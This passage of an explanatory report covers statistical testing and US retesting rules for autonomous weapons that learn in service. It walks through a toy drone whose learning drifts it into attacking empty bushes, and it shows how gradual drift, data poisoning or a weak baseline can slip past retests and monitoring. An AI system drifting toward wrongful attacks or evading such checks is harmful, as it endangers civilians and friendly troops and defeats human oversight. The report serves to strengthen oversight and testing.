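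The 2024 manual also requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions, and whether they can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour. Learning after the test can weaken both abilities. If the drone's scores gradually rise, it will begin to attack vehicles that it used to refer to its operator, who may notice only that referrals have become less frequent. A test can reveal this if it records how often the drone refers vehicles and uses operators who learned its behaviour months earlier.

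### Comparing the weapon with people

Porter and colleagues advise testers to start from the way institutions certify people, but to test machines more thoroughly. A driving test for a 16-year-old can be short because the examiner can assume the candidate has working perception and wants to stay alive. Testers can't make similar assumptions about a machine.

They also expect the public, the law and soldiers themselves to hold autonomous systems to a higher standard than people. They may well be right, but the higher standard could still be unjustified. Suppose a trained crew wrongly attacks 5 of every 1,000 vehicles it sees, while a drone wrongly attacks 3 and finds just as many targets. If the army rejects the drone because its limit is 1 wrongful attack per 1,000 vehicles, it keeps the crew, which makes more mistakes.

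There are also good reasons to be stricter with the drone than with a human crew. If a fleet of drones inspects ten times as many vehicles as the crews it replaces, it will make six times as many wrongful attacks, even with an error rate 40% lower. Human crews also tend to make different mistakes from one another, while Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. A trained crew's rates for both errors are therefore a reasonable minimum standard, with a tighter limit on mistakes that the whole fleet would share. Drones that learn individually may share fewer mistakes.

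Either standard requires knowing how often trained people make each error, and good public figures are hard to find. Combat records are a poor substitute, because a crew that fails to recognise a tank usually leaves no record of the mistake. An army could get better figures by giving crews and drones the same sensor images of the same vehicles and the same time to decide, then counting both errors for each. If the weapon learns in service, the army would have to repeat the comparison as the weapon changed.

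## How many trials are needed, and what learning does to the count

A test that counts both kinds of error can still include far too few trials. Suppose an army wants to show that its drone wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it meets. Testing it on 100 civilian vehicles without an error would be weak evidence, because a drone that attacks 1 in 100 has a 37% chance of the same result.

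### Counting error-free trials

Let p be the probability of an error in one trial, where a trial is one civilian vehicle driven past the drone. The drone gets through a single trial without an error with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a drone with an error rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

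(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest number of trials:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

For small p, the number of trials needed is close to 3/p, so each tenfold cut in the error rate requires about ten times as many trials. The 95% means that a drone with an error rate at or above the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that a drone with a clean record has a 95% chance of being good enough.

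A drone that meets the required error rate can still fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. Even at 1 in 10,000, it would fail the full test about one time in four. Testers who expect an error or two therefore have to plan a longer test from the start. Testers also need separate trials with real targets to measure how often the drone fails to engage.

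*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied the same formula to driverless cars. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because testers would have to observe about 96 deaths.

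### What the count assumes

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent, they represent the conditions of use, and the weapon stays the same throughout.

Trials are independent if the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next. Suppose the testers make 2,995 passes with 300 lorries, driving each past the drone about ten times. If the drone always treats a given lorry the same way, they have only about 300 separate trials, enough to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000. Errors can also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a driverless car that meets a sudden change in conditions and makes several mistakes in a row. Salako and Zhao found that wrongly assuming independence can make claims about reliability very optimistic.

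For these reasons, Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) counts each complete decision as a trial, not each camera reading, and still treats independence as an approximation at best. They also found that records that show a failure occurred but not its type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

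If a drone learns during the test, its trials are not independent, because trial 40 changes the parameters it uses in trial 41. Testers can switch learning off during the trials, but the result then applies only to the frozen version they tested.

An overall error rate is an average over the mix of scenes the weapon will encounter in service, so representative trials contain the same mix. If only 5% of the 2,995 trials take place in wooded hills, testers have about 150 trials there. Even if the weapon makes no errors in those 150, testers can't rule out an error rate of nearly 2% in the hills. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of 12 combinations of terrain, light and weather would take 35,940 trials.

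A fixed model can also fail this condition if its surroundings drift. Learning can cause a different problem by changing which scenes matter. Having few empty bushes in the test mattered little while the toy drone ignored them, but it made the test a poor one once the drone learned to attack them.

Learning most directly breaks the assumption that the weapon stays the same. If the error rate changes from trial to trial, a test with no errors limits only the average rate over the whole test, not the rate at the end. Suppose a drone makes no errors in its first 2,000 trials, then learns something that raises its error rate to 2 in 1,000 for the remaining 995. It has a 14% chance of passing the test with no errors, compared with about 0.25% for a drone that had the higher rate throughout, although both end the test with twice the permitted error rate.

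Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that software updates can also undermine the constant failure rate that calculations about driverless cars often assume. If an army released a new version every week and tested each from scratch, it would need 155,740 error-free trials a year. If 100 drones each learned separately and testers treated each drone's weekly state as a new version, it would need about 15.6 million.

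### Reusing old trials after an update

Discarding every old trial after a small update seems wasteful, but testers who keep them all are assuming that the update changed nothing important. Medical statisticians face a similar choice when they want to reuse data from an earlier study. One of their methods, the power prior (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000), gives the old data a weight between 0 (ignore them) and 1 (treat them like new data).

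The name "power prior" comes from using the weight, a, as an exponent. If the old version completed m trials without an error, the probability of that record was (1 − p)ᵐ. Raising this to the power a gives (1 − p)^(a·m), the probability of a clean record in a·m trials. *A basket trial design based on power priors* (2023) gives the general rule for pass-or-fail data with a fixed weight, which is to multiply the numbers of old passes and failures by the weight and add them to the new ones. If analysts start by treating all error rates as equally likely, the number of trials needed differs by only one from the number given by the earlier formula.

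| Weight on 2,995 old trials | They count as about | New error-free trials needed, about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2,696 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 1,498 | 1,498 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 2,696 |
| 0 | 0 | 2,995 |

If trials of the old version count at half weight, testers need about 1,500 new trials to restore the original claim. Discounting old trials also discounts their failures, so a low weight isn't always cautious. If the old version failed four times, those failures would count as only two.

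Military testers have begun to study these methods. In research for the Pentagon's operational test office, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, combined results from developmental and operational tests of the Stryker family of armoured vehicles. They compared fixing the weight used to combine the results with estimating it alongside the other unknown quantities. Estimating the weight requires fewer assumptions but much more computing.

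The weight is hard to justify. *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that a wrong fixed weight can bias the result and produce more false positives. Here, a false positive means passing a drone that should fail. Suppose testers give the old trials half weight, but the update has changed the drone so much that those trials are irrelevant. If they run 1,498 new trials, a drone with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 22% chance of passing, instead of the intended 5%.

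Analysts could instead use the data to set the weight given to the old trials. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) reviews several methods that give the old data more weight when they resemble the new data. When errors are rare, this resemblance is almost meaningless. If the old version had no errors in 2,995 trials and the new one has none in 300, the two records agree perfectly, but a new version with an error rate of 1 in 300 would still complete 300 trials without an error 37% of the time.

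Someone still has to decide whether the old trials are relevant. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) acknowledges that its methods can't identify an unsuitable study. Engineers can at least examine what they changed in an ordinary update, but when the weapon itself learns, perhaps nobody knows what changed. A single weight for all the old trials may also be wrong for every one of them. For the toy drone, old trials with tanks in open country are still informative, while those with empty bushes are now misleading.

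Another approach is to ask assessors how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old, then calculate the most pessimistic result consistent with their answers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied this to a driverless car moving from winter to summer, with a hypothetical assessor who was 90% sure that summer was no more dangerous. 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, roughly what a weight of 0.12 would give. Further winter data added less and less because it could not remove the doubt about summer. The car itself stayed the same, and the researchers left software updates for future work.

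### How small risks add up

Suppose each weekly update has a 1% chance of adding a dangerous fault. The chance of a year without one is 0.99⁵², or 59%, so the chance of at least one is about 41%. If retests catch nine faults in ten, the weekly chance that a fault gets through falls to 0.1%, and the yearly chance to about 5%. If updates were daily and each had the same 0.1% chance of letting a fault through, the yearly chance would be about 31%.

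These figures depend heavily on how well the retests catch faults. A retest with 230 trials has a 90% chance of exposing a fault that appears in 1 trial in 100, but only a 21% chance of exposing one that appears in 1 in 1,000. To check the claim that retests catch nine faults in ten, engineers could plant known faults in test versions and see how many the testers find. By the same formula as before, the testers would have to catch 29 planted faults in a row to show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 90% of such faults, though real faults may be harder to find.

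A drone that learns after every flight goes through many more versions. If each flight carries a 0.1% chance of a dangerous change, a drone that flies 300 times has a 26% chance of at least one. A unit of 100 such drones, each learning separately, would have about 30 dangerous changes on average.

### Evidence beyond live trials

Few armies could drive 30,000 vehicles past a drone after each update, so they need other evidence, which is harder to get for learning software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance, which makes operational testing more important. But it also argues that some systems have requirements so strict that failure-free operation alone can't feasibly demonstrate their reliability.

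**Designed experiments** vary several conditions at once according to a plan. Suppose testers care about distance, cover, light and weather, with three settings for each. That makes 81 combinations, but a well-chosen set of nine runs includes every pairing of settings from any two conditions. The runs can show which conditions affect the drone most. They can't establish a rate of 1 in 1,000, and they can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions combine, such as long range, heavy cover and low sun.

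The plan also relies on the drone behaving predictably between the tested points, so that if it recognises a tank at 500 metres and at 700, it also does so at 600. No underlying theory supports that assumption, and machine-learning systems can react chaotically to small changes in input, according to *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense's developmental test office.

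Simulation lets testers run many more trials, including ones too dangerous or complicated to stage. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends running the weapon's actual software on its intended processors, since substitutes may hide important failures. The government may therefore have to buy rights to the software.

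Running more trials in a flawed simulator doesn't correct its flaws. Suppose the simulator contains no smoke, although smoke appears in 2% of real scenes, and the drone wrongly attacks in one smoky scene in ten. Smoke alone then causes 2 errors per 1,000 real scenes. Testers could complete 29,956 simulated trials without an error and report an error rate below 1 in 10,000, when the real rate is at least 20 times that. A timing error between simulated sensors and software can have similar effects. Live trials can expose such flaws, but they usually cover a small part of what the simulator covers, and a simulator that matches the live results may still be wrong elsewhere.

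The US Air Force still flies real aircraft partly to check its computer models. It did so in July 2026, when it fired a missile from an uncrewed YFQ-44A at a digital target, according to DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026). A human operator controls weapon release on that aircraft.

**Adversarial search** uses software to look for scenes in which the weapon fails. A search that varied hull and leaves for the updated toy drone would quickly find the empty bush, whereas random trials in open country might never include one. But the share of scenes failed in a search doesn't measure the weapon's error rate in service, because the search picks difficult scenes. If the drone errs in 5% of trials in dense cover, and dense cover makes up 1% of the scenes it meets in service, those errors add only 0.05 percentage points to its overall error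 rate.

Zhao and colleagues describe related problems with driverless cars. Testers can cover every scenario on their list and still not know how much risk remains, so they can't use the list to decide when to stop. Fixing more faults doesn't necessarily make the car much safer. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Testers may find many of these and miss a fault that appears every five years. With a faulty simulator, they may also find failures that could never happen in reality.

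**Formal verification** uses mathematics to prove that software obeys a stated rule for every input in a defined set. Suppose the rule for the toy drone is that it never attacks when less than half of the hull is visible. The factory version's score is H, the visible share of the hull, and it attacks at 0.5 or more, so it obeys the rule in every possible scene, which no number of trials could show. The updated version scores 1.36H + 0.84G, where G is the share of leaves. A verification tool would find that with no hull and 60% leaves, the score is 0.504 and the drone attacks. Because the check is automatic, engineers could repeat it after every change to the parameters.

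The proof covers only the rule as written. If the camera software mistakes a log for a hull, H is wrong, and the drone can attack the log without breaking the rule. The rule would also permit an attack on a captured tank now driven by friendly troops, because it has no condition on who is inside. Proofs are also hard to scale to large models. The Department of Defense's example is a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons, while image-recognition models can have hundreds of millions of parameters. Proofs commonly assume exact arithmetic, but many models use rounded numbers, and the rounding errors can build up.

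### What test programmes have done

Driverless taxis have come closest to the distances in RAND's calculation. Waymo, an American operator, reported more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It also reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies that its taxis had about 185. By Kalra and Paddock's method, that is enough to estimate the injury-crash rate to within about 14%, if the rate was constant.

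Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and RAND's 275 million miles would have to be driven without one. The system would also have to stay unchanged over those miles, whereas Waymo's total spans several years of software updates. Most importantly for weapons, Waymo built up this record while its cars were already in service. The company calls its road data "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to judge whether its software is ready for release.

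Armed forces seldom publish comparable totals. One of the better-documented programmes put machine-learning pilots in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, including in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team made 21 test flights there, which DefenseScoop (2024) dated to between December 2022 and September 2023. Even if all 21 had used the same software and gone perfectly, they could have ruled out only a failure rate above about 13% per flight. Each flight could include several manoeuvres, so counting manoeuvres might support a stronger claim, but manoeuvres on the same flight would not be fully independent.

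Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code. It could test an AI pilot, update it with flight data and fly the new version within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. An official there said that live flights were critical for checking how the AI's behaviour differed from its behaviour in the simulator. The flights were useful for that and for showing that such software could fly safely in a dogfight, but not for establishing that any one version had a low error rate.

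There is even less public evidence about drones that choose their own targets. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a January 2026 demonstration in Sweden in which a small drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. By the formula for error-free trials, one success shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%.

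## Retesting after a change: the United States rules

No army can repeat thousands of live trials every time a weapon changes, so a rule on retesting must specify which changes require it and how much testing each one needs. The main American rule is Section 3 of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and has no provisions specific to weapons that learn in service.

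### The steps in Section 3

The retesting rules take effect after a weapon's first full round of operational testing, and they have four steps.

1. The weapon's owner, usually a military service, collects data from the weapon.
2. Testers check any further change to make sure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. They use simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible.
3. During these checks, testers look for new operating states and other relevant changes. They then run extra tests on each new or revised state to find out how the weapon behaves in it.
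4. If the state transition matrix has changed, the whole weapon may have to go through operational testing again.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, decides how much the services must do at most of these steps. The owner must also monitor the weapon for changes in its design or surroundings that require more tests.

The directive doesn't list the critical safety features, so each programme has to identify its own. For the drone from the wooded hills, they might include obeying a recall order, staying inside its permitted area, and leaving a vehicle alone when less than half of it is visible. A retest covers only the features the programme has identified. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems describes a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023) of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After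 the aircraft had gone through the mandatory safety processes, a team of experts mapped what controlled each function and asked how each command could cause harm, for instance by coming too late or lasting too long. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, and the flight testers made 49 changes to their procedures.

Section 3 also covers changing a weapon to correct its behaviour. Testers must confirm that people can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data, and before fielding, senior officials check that this is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Learning on the individual weapon makes such corrections less predictable. Suppose engineers see the toy drone from the hills attacking bushes and send every drone a correction that lowers the leaf parameter by 0.84. The hills drone stops attacking empty bushes. The correction also lowers the leaf parameter of its twin,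 which stayed in open country, from 0 to −0.84. The twin used to attack a tank with half its hull visible in a scene half covered by leaves, but now it scores that tank at 0.08 and flies on. Engineers could avoid this by loading one tested set of parameters onto every drone, but that would erase whatever each had learned.

### Operating states and the transition matrix

The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system." The state transition matrix shows whether the system can move from one state to another. Suppose a drone has four states: searching, tracking an object, attacking it and returning to base. Its matrix could look like this, with "yes" on the diagonal because the drone can remain in any state.

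| From | To search | To track | To attack | To return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Return | No | No | No | Yes |

Suppose an update adds a fifth state, waiting, in which the drone circles above a half-hidden vehicle until the vehicle comes into the open. Testers would have to find out how long the drone circles, whether it confuses the vehicle with another one, and whether it still obeys a recall order. They would also have to fill in nine new entries in the matrix, which grows from 16 entries to 25. The most important new entry is whether the drone can go straight from waiting to attacking or must first return to tracking, where it checks the vehicle's identity again.

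An update could also change the matrix without adding a state. If the entry from search to attack changed from "no" to "yes", the drone could attack without first tracking its target. Removing this safeguard from every mission would be a strong reason to retest the whole weapon, but the directive leaves that decision to the test office.

The drone that learned in the hills still has the same four states and the same matrix. It still searches, tracks and then attacks, but it now attacks empty bushes. Testers who looked only for new states and transitions would find nothing to test. The general duty to test any further change would still apply, but someone would first have to notice the change.

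The definitions can also be read much more broadly. A matrix that describes the drone's "ability" to change state could contain probabilities. If the drone used to attack 30 of every 100 objects it tracked and now attacks 45, the entry from track to attack has risen from 0.30 to 0.45. An operating state could also include the full set of parameters, since they are a vector and reflect the system's status. Almost any learning would then create a new state, and a drone that learned daily would need extra tests daily.

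Probabilities also depend on what the drone encounters. Even a drone with a fixed model will attack a larger share of the objects it tracks if more of them are tanks. Testers would have to show the old and new versions the same scenes before they could attribute a rise in that share to learning.

### When senior officials review the weapon again

The directive requires the senior officials who approve autonomous weapons to review a weapon again if a change is so substantial that the weapon falls outside what they approved. The change may be to the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, or targets, or to the countermeasures that planners expect from the enemy. The officials must review the changed weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

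The directive sets no threshold for "substantially". A working group of Pentagon officials can advise a service on whether a weapon needs a review, but only on request. The service that owns the weapon therefore has to recognise first that a change might be large enough to require one.

The drone's move from open country to wooded hills might require a new review even if it had learned nothing, because the officials may have approved it only for open country. Whether its learning requires a new review depends on what they approved. If they approved a drone that attacks only when half the hull is visible, a drone that attacks at a glimpse of hull is arguably a different weapon. But they could have approved a drone that learns, as long as it never attacks when less than 40% of the hull is visible. The approval would then cover any learning within that limit. Without a measurable limit, an approval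 for "a drone that learns" could cover almost anything the drone became.

Weapons that are exempt from senior review stay exempt if they learn, because the exemptions depend on how the military intends to use the weapon. A ship's defensive gun that adjusted how it recognized incoming missiles would still be exempt from senior review, though not from testing, if an operator supervised it and it fired only at objects, not people.

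In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the two reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. Section 3 still applies, so changes must still be tested, and a separate duty to carry out legal reviews also remains. But three people outside the programme no longer have to confirm that the tests took place. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and doesn't require a review once the emergency is over.

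### What the 2024 manual requires

The Department of Defense's manual for operational testers, Manual 5000.101, took effect in December 2024 and is more specific about learning. Test plans must explain when, how and how often a weapon's models train, including whether they train during the tests. They must also identify the regression tests that follow training, track versions of the data and models, and relate changes in performance to earlier results. Testers have to describe any emergent behaviour, meaning unexpected behaviour that nobody programmed, as a system learns from the data it encounters.

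The manual also fills a gap in the directive by requiring programme managers to list the events that will trigger new operational tests after fielding, though it doesn't suggest any. For the hills drone, a manager might require a retest if it moved to new terrain, or if its decisions differed from those of the tested version in more than 1% of a fixed set of recorded scenes. Writing the triggers in advance matters because a unit that relies on a drone every day will have reasons to call any later change minor.

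Another requirement is an independent test set, which testers keep hidden from the developers. It has to include scenes unlike those in the training data, and it should grow over time. If the drone keeps learning during a test, the hidden scenes become training data, and a good score on the next retest may show only that the drone remembers them. Testers can avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it, or by switching learning off and testing separately how the drone learns.

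After fielding, test organisations must support monitoring that can detect data drift in time to act on it. The monitoring may include automatic alerts and a way to return the weapon to an earlier version or a safer mode. Programme managers also need a strategy to keep field data from harming the model's behaviour.

The manual's largest limitation is that it concentrates on supervised learning, in which software trains on examples with correct answers attached, because test methods for it are the most mature. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until their test procedures catch up. The toy drone used supervised learning when its software trained on a second drone's confirmation of the tank. If it had instead adjusted itself to win more points for confirmed hits, it would have been using reinforcement learning. Either drone could end up attacking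 the same bush, and the directive covers both equally, but the manual gives testers detailed instructions only for the first.

### What the 2025 guidebook advises

The Department of Defense's non-binding guidebook has a section on systems that learn in service. It recommends that testers evaluate how well a system adapts during operation, as well as how well it performs on the day of the test.

Testers could do this by giving 50 copies of the drone 50 different simulated histories, such as six months in wet hills, a desert or a city, and then putting every copy through the same test. If all 50 pass, testers can use the formula for error-free trials to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of such histories produce a drone that fails. Getting that figure below 1% would take 299 histories, again with no failures. The result would apply only to histories like the simulated ones,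 and an enemy trying to mislead the drone would choose a different kind.

According to the guidebook, learning is harder to test when the task is complex, the incoming data vary a lot, and the weapon depends heavily on the part that learns. Regression tests are the usual way to detect the effects of drift, so a weapon that is hard to retest is a poor candidate for learning in service. Designers can make retesting easier early on, for example by ensuring that the parameters are easy to copy off a drone and run on a test computer.

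Another section covers testing after the military has accepted a weapon. It says that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, partly because many of the worst failures are very rare. It therefore recommends continuous monitoring, regular tests in realistic scenarios, analysis of operational data, and red teams that try to make the weapon fail. It also acknowledges that this work requires staff and data protection, and interrupts operations. It doesn't say how often to test or what result should take a weapon out of service.

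That section also presents monitoring mainly as a way to help a system adapt and improve, with little on how to tell whether an adaptation was a mistake. It lists useful methods, but a tester with the drone from the hills would find no procedure there for deciding whether this month's version may fly.

The guidebook also summarises the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a 2023 American initiative that is not legally binding. Under the declaration, states should use processes such as monitoring to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded in military systems that teach themselves or update continuously. This wording is close to that of Section 3. According to the guidebook, 58 countries have endorsed the declaration, including the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Australia. Russia, China and India are not among them.

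### A weapon that changes every day

Suppose an army has 100 drones that each adjust their parameters every night after flying. Under Section 3, testers have to check any further change to the system, but they could define a change in several ways.

| Definition of a change | How to detect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference in the parameters | Compare the files | Every drone changes every night, often with no effect on its behaviour |
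| A different decision on a fixed set of recorded scenes | Run the scenes through the tested version and the current one | Misses changes that affect only other scenes |
| A higher rate of wrongful attacks or missed targets | Count both errors in new trials | Takes many trials |
| A new operating state or transition | Inspect the software and its logs | Misses a drone that attacks the wrong things in the usual order |

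The second definition is probably the best for daily use. It is a form of differential testing, a method the 2024 manual mentions, which compares the outputs of similar systems to find disagreements. In the earlier toy drone example with four scenes, the drone makes the same decision about the tank in the open before and after learning, but different decisions about the other three scenes. Testers would know at once that the drone's behavior had changed, though they would still have to work out which decisions were right.

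They would also have to choose the right version to compare against. Suppose the drone at first attacks only when at least half the hull is visible, and learning lowers that limit by 0.2 percentage points each night. If an army retests only after a shift of more than 5 points and compares each version with the previous night's, it will never retest, even though after 180 nights the drone will attack with just 14% of the hull visible. If it compares each version with the last one that passed a test, it will retest on night 26. The directive uses the right baseline for a new senior review, namely what the officials previously approved, but Section 3 doesn't specify a baseline for ordinary retests.

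When a drone learns on board, a mechanic could see that its parameter file had changed since yesterday, but not whether the change mattered. An operator might notice a strange attack but would probably miss a gradual shift in behavior. Testers could measure that shift if the drone sent them its parameters, but somebody would have to pay for the link, the storage and the staff.

The directive makes the service that owns the weapon responsible for monitoring it, but the wording doesn't clearly cover learning. The service must look for changes to the "system design or operational environment". Before fielding, senior officials check that a monitoring regime covers changes in the environment, the incoming data and the weapon's use. Neither list mentions changes that a weapon makes to itself. A programme manager could argue that the drone's design includes its learning algorithm and that this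 algorithm hasn't changed. The duty to test "any further changes to the system" is broad enough to include learning, so the rules cover testing these changes better than detecting them.

For counter-drone weapons, a September 2026 memorandum bars the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under this rule, somebody has to prove that a change is important before another review can start.

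### Whether the rule forbids learning

A duty to test every change, if read strictly, seems to rule out learning in service. Drones that learned every night would each need a test every morning, and the previous section showed that a single full test can take thousands of trials. The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions or even trillions of combinations of conditions, so even a very large retest would cover a tiny fraction of them. Retesting would most hinder weapons whose value lies in adapting quickly. If an enemy repaints its lorries every week and each retest takes two weeks, every update to the drones will be out of date before its retest ends.

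The directive is more flexible than this objection implies. It requires "appropriate" tests of changes and "tailored" tests of new states, so a small change can get a small test. The main purpose is to show that critical safety features still work, which takes less testing than measuring the weapon's whole performance again. The directive also encourages automated testing. If a computer can run 20 recorded scenes a second through the drone's software, it can finish 10,000 in just over eight minutes. If the drone should hold fire in every scene and does, testers can rule out a wrongful-attack rate above about 1 in 3,300 for scenes of that kind.

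An overnight check like this covers only recognition, and only in the situations recorded. It also becomes less informative with repetition. If an army rejects each version that fails on the same 10,000 scenes, after a year it has selected drones partly for doing well on those scenes. Adding new scenes, as the 2024 manual recommends, reduces the problem. If the check wrongly failed a sound version 1% of the time, the army would also ground about one sound drone a day in a fleet of 100.

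The army could combine these checks with a delay. Each drone would fly with its last tested parameters while a copy of its software learned in the background. Overnight, the computer would test the copy and load it onto the drone only if it passed. Section 3 requires tests but doesn't require a person to sign off on each release, so an automatic system like this might comply. The drone would adapt a day late, but still faster than most engineering teams could update it.

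The objection is strongest for a weapon that changes its behaviour mid-mission based on what it learns, because nobody can test that change before it affects an attack. An army that wanted such a weapon would have to limit in advance how far the weapon's behaviour could change, then test it at those limits. Section 3 doesn't clearly permit or prohibit this approach, so the test office would have to decide.

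### Who applies the rules

Congress created the operational test office in 1983 to judge new weapons independently of the services that buy them. Under the directive, the office sets standards for collecting data after fielding and for testing later changes. It approves operational test plans for the largest programmes and any others it oversees.

The office now has fewer people to do this because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it in May 2025 to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

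Staffing matters especially for Section 3 because many of its steps depend on the director's instructions. A small office might set one general standard and leave the services to apply it. That could work for automated regression tests, but it would work less well for questions such as whether a changed matrix requires a whole-system retest, because someone has to study the particular weapon. The services must test changes even if the office gives no instructions, but they also want to keep their weapons in use.

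Other organisations are taking on some of the testing. In September 2026, Hegseth started a project to set up a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A provision in the Senate's defence bill would authorise a similar command with its own operational test authority. Testers who work beside the users would see field data sooner and might notice changes in a weapon's behaviour earlier. But a command that both tests and deploys a weapon has an incentive to pass it, particularly during a war.

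A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a central repository of test facilities across the country, including those of universities and companies, and allow regional test hubs. This could make it easier to find a range for a retest, but it wouldn't supply independent people to judge the results.

### Revising the directive

The rules are under revision. In NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, the White House allowed 90 days for updating the directive. That period ended on 3 September, and no new version had appeared publicly by early December. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive.

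The memorandum sets two aims that could conflict in the revision. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires testing, and requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, which would be a demanding standard for a drone that moves from open country to wooded hills. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for AI in national security, including methods for maintaining systems in use. The White House reviews these methods, and some may not become public.

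NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This would cover a manufacturer that combined what many drones had learned and sent out the result without asking. It doesn't clearly cover a drone that modifies itself, since no company or adversary makes that change. An enemy who poisons the drone's data is a harder case, because the enemy causes the change but the drone's own software carries it out.

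Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter of 12 June, reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he asked whether the department had properly analysed how the changes might increase risks to American troops. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians, and that other countries might close their bases or airspace to the United States in response. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded hastily. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the existing reviews work, because the department has revealed little about which weapons have gone through them.

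The Pentagon can currently rewrite the directive on its own, but Congress may put some of the rules into law. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 would make the existing review process a legal requirement and add criteria for testing. The operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt. Weapons would need to allow human supervision, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and include ways to intervene or end an attack.

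Two provisions would be especially useful for weapons that learn. Each weapon would have to keep records of its target-selection data and logic, which testers could use to compare its decisions before and after a period of learning. The Pentagon would also have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. One unit may dismiss an odd attack on a bush as bad luck, but five similar reports from different units would suggest that the drones have learned something wrong. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its policy with many of the same issues in mind, but it leaves more of the detail to the department.

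Neither version is law. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, and senators had not returned to the bill by mid-November, when committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't enact a final version by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and committees under Democratic control start again.

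## Monitoring the weapon over months and years of service

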